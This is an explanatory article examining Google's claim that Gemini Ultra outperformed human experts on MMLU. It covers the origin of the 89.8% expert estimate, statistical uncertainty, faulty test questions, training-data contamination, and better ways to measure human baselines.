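Ultra's failure to clearly outperform GPT-4 made some observers wonder whether language models were approaching a limit. The Decoder raised the question in December 2023, noting that Bill Gates thought they were. Mollick considered it possible but unlikely. He guessed that Google had trained a model to GPT-4's level and stopped there, and that better ones would follow. Google has released several more generations of Gemini since 1.5, and these and its competitors' newer models far outperform both Ultra and GPT-4.

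## Did Ultra outperform human experts?

Google compared Ultra's score of 90.04% on MMLU with an estimate of how human experts would score, as it had no actual expert scores. The estimate, 89.8%, comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the test, "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding". Ultra was the first model to exceed it, but only by 0.24 points. The estimate also rested partly on guesses, and about one MMLU question in fifteen is faulty.

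Google worded the claim in several ways. The abstract of *Gemini* calls Ultra the first model "to achieve human-expert performance" on MMLU, which could mean only that it matched experts. The body of the report says Ultra was the first model to exceed 89.8%, the level at which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* "gauged" expert performance. In the December announcement, Pichai and Hassabis left out the estimate and called Ultra the first model "to outperform human experts on MMLU". Pichai repeated this on the day of the public release, in Google's *The next chapter of our Gemini era*. Google's product page put Ultra's 90.0% next to a figure of 89.8% labelled "Human expert", so a visitor could easily have assumed that a group of experts had taken the test.

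### Where the 89.8% comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues based their 89.8% estimate of expert accuracy partly on real exam results. Where they had data, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Otherwise, they made "an educated guess". They did not publish a breakdown by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much of the estimate is guesswork. The licensing exam is the one example they give, and it corresponds to MMLU's professional medicine questions, which make up about 2% of the test.

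Even the 87% comes from the real licensing exam, not from MMLU, which uses practice questions that students found online.

The people who did take MMLU were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. They had no special training in the subjects and scored 34.5%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so their score is roughly what you would get by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest.

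The expert estimate therefore describes a team in which a strong medical candidate answers the medical questions, a strong law candidate answers the law questions, and so on through 57 subjects. No single person could be expected to score close to 90% on all of them, so a comparison with any one human would have favored Ultra far more than the one Google made.

Calling some members of this team "experts" is also an overstatement. The high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American teenagers take, so a test-taker at the 95th percentile is a very good high school student rather than a psychologist.

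### A lead of 34 questions

Ultra's lead of 0.24 percentage points equals about 34 of the 14,042 test questions in the public version of MMLU. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page lists 13,937 distinct questions, so the test contains 105 repeats, about three times Ultra's lead.

A score on any exam also depends on which questions happen to be in it. If we treat MMLU's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions its authors might have collected, the standard error of a 90% score is

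√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 14,042) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points.

The standard error of Ultra's score is slightly larger than its 0.24-point lead over the human-expert figure of 89.8%. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 89.8% would score 90.04% or higher about one time in six. Ultra did get more than 89.8% of these questions right, but that is weak evidence that it would do so on another set of the same kind.

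This calculation treats the 89.8% as exact, which it isn't. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues had to guess for half of the test, and their guesses were half a point too low on average. Correcting them would raise the estimate by a quarter of a point and put Ultra's score below it. Nobody can guess exam results that precisely, so Ultra's score is best described as about the same as the estimate.

That description also depends on the prompting method. Ultra scored about 84%, nearly six points below the human-expert estimate, when it answered directly instead of using uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

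### Faulty questions

Some of MMLU's questions have no fair answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total. Fourteen of them did the checking. For each question, they asked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether MMLU's answer key listed that option. They looked for each question's original source and consulted textbooks or official websites when they couldn't find it.

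After weighting the subjects by size, "Are We Done with MMLU?" estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions, or about 910, contain an error. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key. One virology answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, some questions had been cut in the wrong place, so the end of the question appeared as option A and the real option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

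Virology has few questions, however, so it contributes only about a tenth of the errors. Professional law contributes about 30%, because it has 1,534 questions and 18 of the 100 in the sample were faulty. Many of the faulty questions had more than one defensible answer, and the law questions often don't state their jurisdiction. Nine subjects had no errors in the sample.

The checkers could also be wrong. In five error-prone subjects, three people checked the same questions. They agreed almost perfectly on college chemistry and formal logic but less well on virology and human sexuality. The overall error rate is probably close to 6.49%, but the estimate isn't precise to two decimal places.

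It is tempting to subtract 6.49% from 100% and conclude that the highest fair score is 93.5%. This is too low, because someone who knows the subject will still match the key on some faulty questions:

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Can a knowledgeable person match the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | Often, if the intended meaning is easy to guess |
| More than one right answer | 1.54% | About half the time, if two options are right |
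| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | No, except by making a mistake |
| No right answer | 0.62% | Only by luck |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | Sometimes |

If this person loses marks only on questions where the answer key is wrong, the highest fair score is 98.6%. If they match the key on half of the questions that are unclear or have several right answers, and on a quarter of those with no right answer, the highest fair score is about 96%. A model that had memorised the key could score higher without knowing any more about the subjects.

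Ultra led human experts by only about 34 questions, and roughly 910 of MMLU's questions are faulty, so the test can't show which of two scores near 90% reflects more knowledge. Such errors do change rankings. When Gema and colleagues counted only the sound virology questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to first, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 91%.

The errors may have hurt Ultra in the comparison. The expert estimate drew on real exams, which presumably have better answer keys than MMLU. If the strong candidates would get 89.8% of the sound questions right and match the key on half of the faulty ones, they would score about 87% on MMLU. If Ultra also matched the key on half of the faulty questions, it got about 93% of the sound ones right. So its true lead could be several points instead of a quarter of a point.

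This argument fails if Ultra matched the answer key on faulty questions because it had seen them in training. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggested memorisation as a possible reason. This could also happen without memorisation, because most of the faulty questions in both subjects had several right answers, and a model can easily pick the one in the key without having seen it before.

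### Had Ultra seen the questions in training?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or closely related text in a model's training data, is a particular worry with MMLU. Its questions came from free websites, so many were online before the test existed, and the test itself has been online since 2020. To keep the test fair, a developer has to find the original practice exams in the training data as well as copies of MMLU.

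Google said it searched its training data for test material and removed what it found. It checked again after training, found "some minor issues", and decided not to publish results on some tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. It did not explain how the search worked, and common methods miss a lot of test material.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword MMLU's test questions until a standard contamination filter no longer recognised them. Such filters look for sequences of words that two texts share. They then trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta, on the reworded questions. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since the model went through the reworded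 test 16 times. Passing a filter therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data is free of test questions, though the experiment doesn't show that any developer's model was contaminated to this degree.

Google's own experiment on HellaSwag is closer to what might happen by accident. Google trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on related web text, which brought its score to 96.0%. That text corresponded to HellaSwag's practice questions, not the ones Google scored, so a search for the test questions would not have found it.

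Estimates of how much of MMLU has leaked vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the overlap with GPT-4's training data at about 0.6%. Yang and colleagues cite Meta's finding that over 10% of the test was highly contaminated for Llama 2. The companies used different data and definitions. OpenAI's text matching also misses reworded questions.

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a new test in the style of MMLU. They reworded questions from over 1,000 websites, shuffled the options and kept 10,000 of the questions private. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions and often replaced an option with "None of the other choices", so the gap of nearly 15 points is not a measure of contamination. But they found that some models could reproduce MMLU's answer options word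 for word when given only the question.

A more recent audit is less convincing. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them with their answers. They also reworded 100 questions and tested six models on them, and accuracy fell by about five points on average. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. This is implausible for such a strong model and suggests an error in the testing or scoring. GPT-4o did nine points better on the reworded questions. The web search is still useful evidence that many of the answers are easy to find online.

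None of this work tested Ultra, and outsiders could not inspect its training data. But a very small leak would have been enough to produce the lead. If 1% of the test had leaked, and this had raised Ultra's accuracy on those 140 questions from 75% to 99%, the leak would account for the whole 34-question lead.

### In Google's defence

Hendrycks and colleagues published the 89.8% estimate more than three years before Google announced Ultra, so Google did not choose the target to suit its model. The best model they tested scored 48.9%. Other developers had compared their MMLU scores with the same estimate, and none had passed it. The closest earlier attempt that Gema and colleagues mention came from the YouTube channel AI Explained, which reported 89.0% in 2023 using its own prompting system and also pointed out many of the test's errors.

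Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed the MMLU paper's estimate of expert accuracy. This was a real milestone, though Microsoft surpassed it six days later by getting GPT-4 to 90.10%. The phrase "outperform human experts" is misleading because Ultra only narrowly beat an estimate of how experts would score.

### MMLU after Ultra

Scores above 90% soon stopped being remarkable. By 2025, newer models could reach them without a method like Google's, because they either had more knowledge or wrote out their reasoning by default. Promptfoo's *GPT-4.1 vs GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% and GPT-4o scored 85.7%. Zhao and colleagues had listed GPT-4o at 88.0%, so two published scores for models of the same name differ by 2.3 points, almost ten times Ultra's lead over the expert estimate.

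OpenAI's results table, *simple-evals*, gives 90.3% for o4-mini at its high setting and 92.9% for o3, with no special prompt listed for either. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. MMLU became less useful because so many of its questions were faulty that a better model had little left to gain. From its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, o3 improved by only half a point on MMLU, from 92.8% to 93.3%, but by almost five points on GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

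Developers were still advertising MMLU scores in 2025. OpenAI quoted one even for the smallest version of GPT-4.1, which scored 80.1%, when it launched the model that April. In July 2025 it stopped adding new models to *simple-evals*. The launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model, opens with scores on much harder tests: 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. MMLU is now used mainly in research, for instance in studies of contamination and prompting.

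### Measuring people instead of estimating them

Most benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, counted 305 papers without a human baseline and 146 with one. Hendrycks and colleagues at least gave a human score and explained roughly where it came from.

*TasteVal* (2026), a newer test of how well AI systems design experiments, sets a higher standard for expert baselines. It recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. Doing this for MMLU's 57 subjects would be very expensive, which helps explain why MMLU used exam statistics.

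Exam records can also provide a measured human baseline if they cover the questions given to the models. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) uses such records for a multi-subject test in Chinese, on which test-takers averaged 68.2%. That figure isn't directly comparable with MMLU's 89.8%, because the questions are different and 68.2% is the average candidate's score rather than that of the top few per cent.

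Even when people are recruited to take a test, the human score depends on who they are. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Local students with a background in English scored 80.8%. Online workers who described themselves as English-language experts scored 68.5%, slightly below the other online workers (69.0%). The paper attributes this to the recruitment website being unclear about what kind of expertise counted.

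For this reason, developers following *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and describe how they arrived at any expert judgment they use instead.

The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting the percentage the system outperforms. It also recommends keeping the questions private and having an outside party audit the results. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, because the goal is to compare AI with people in general, not specialists. Ultra would probably have outperformed nearly all adults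 in such a sample on MMLU.
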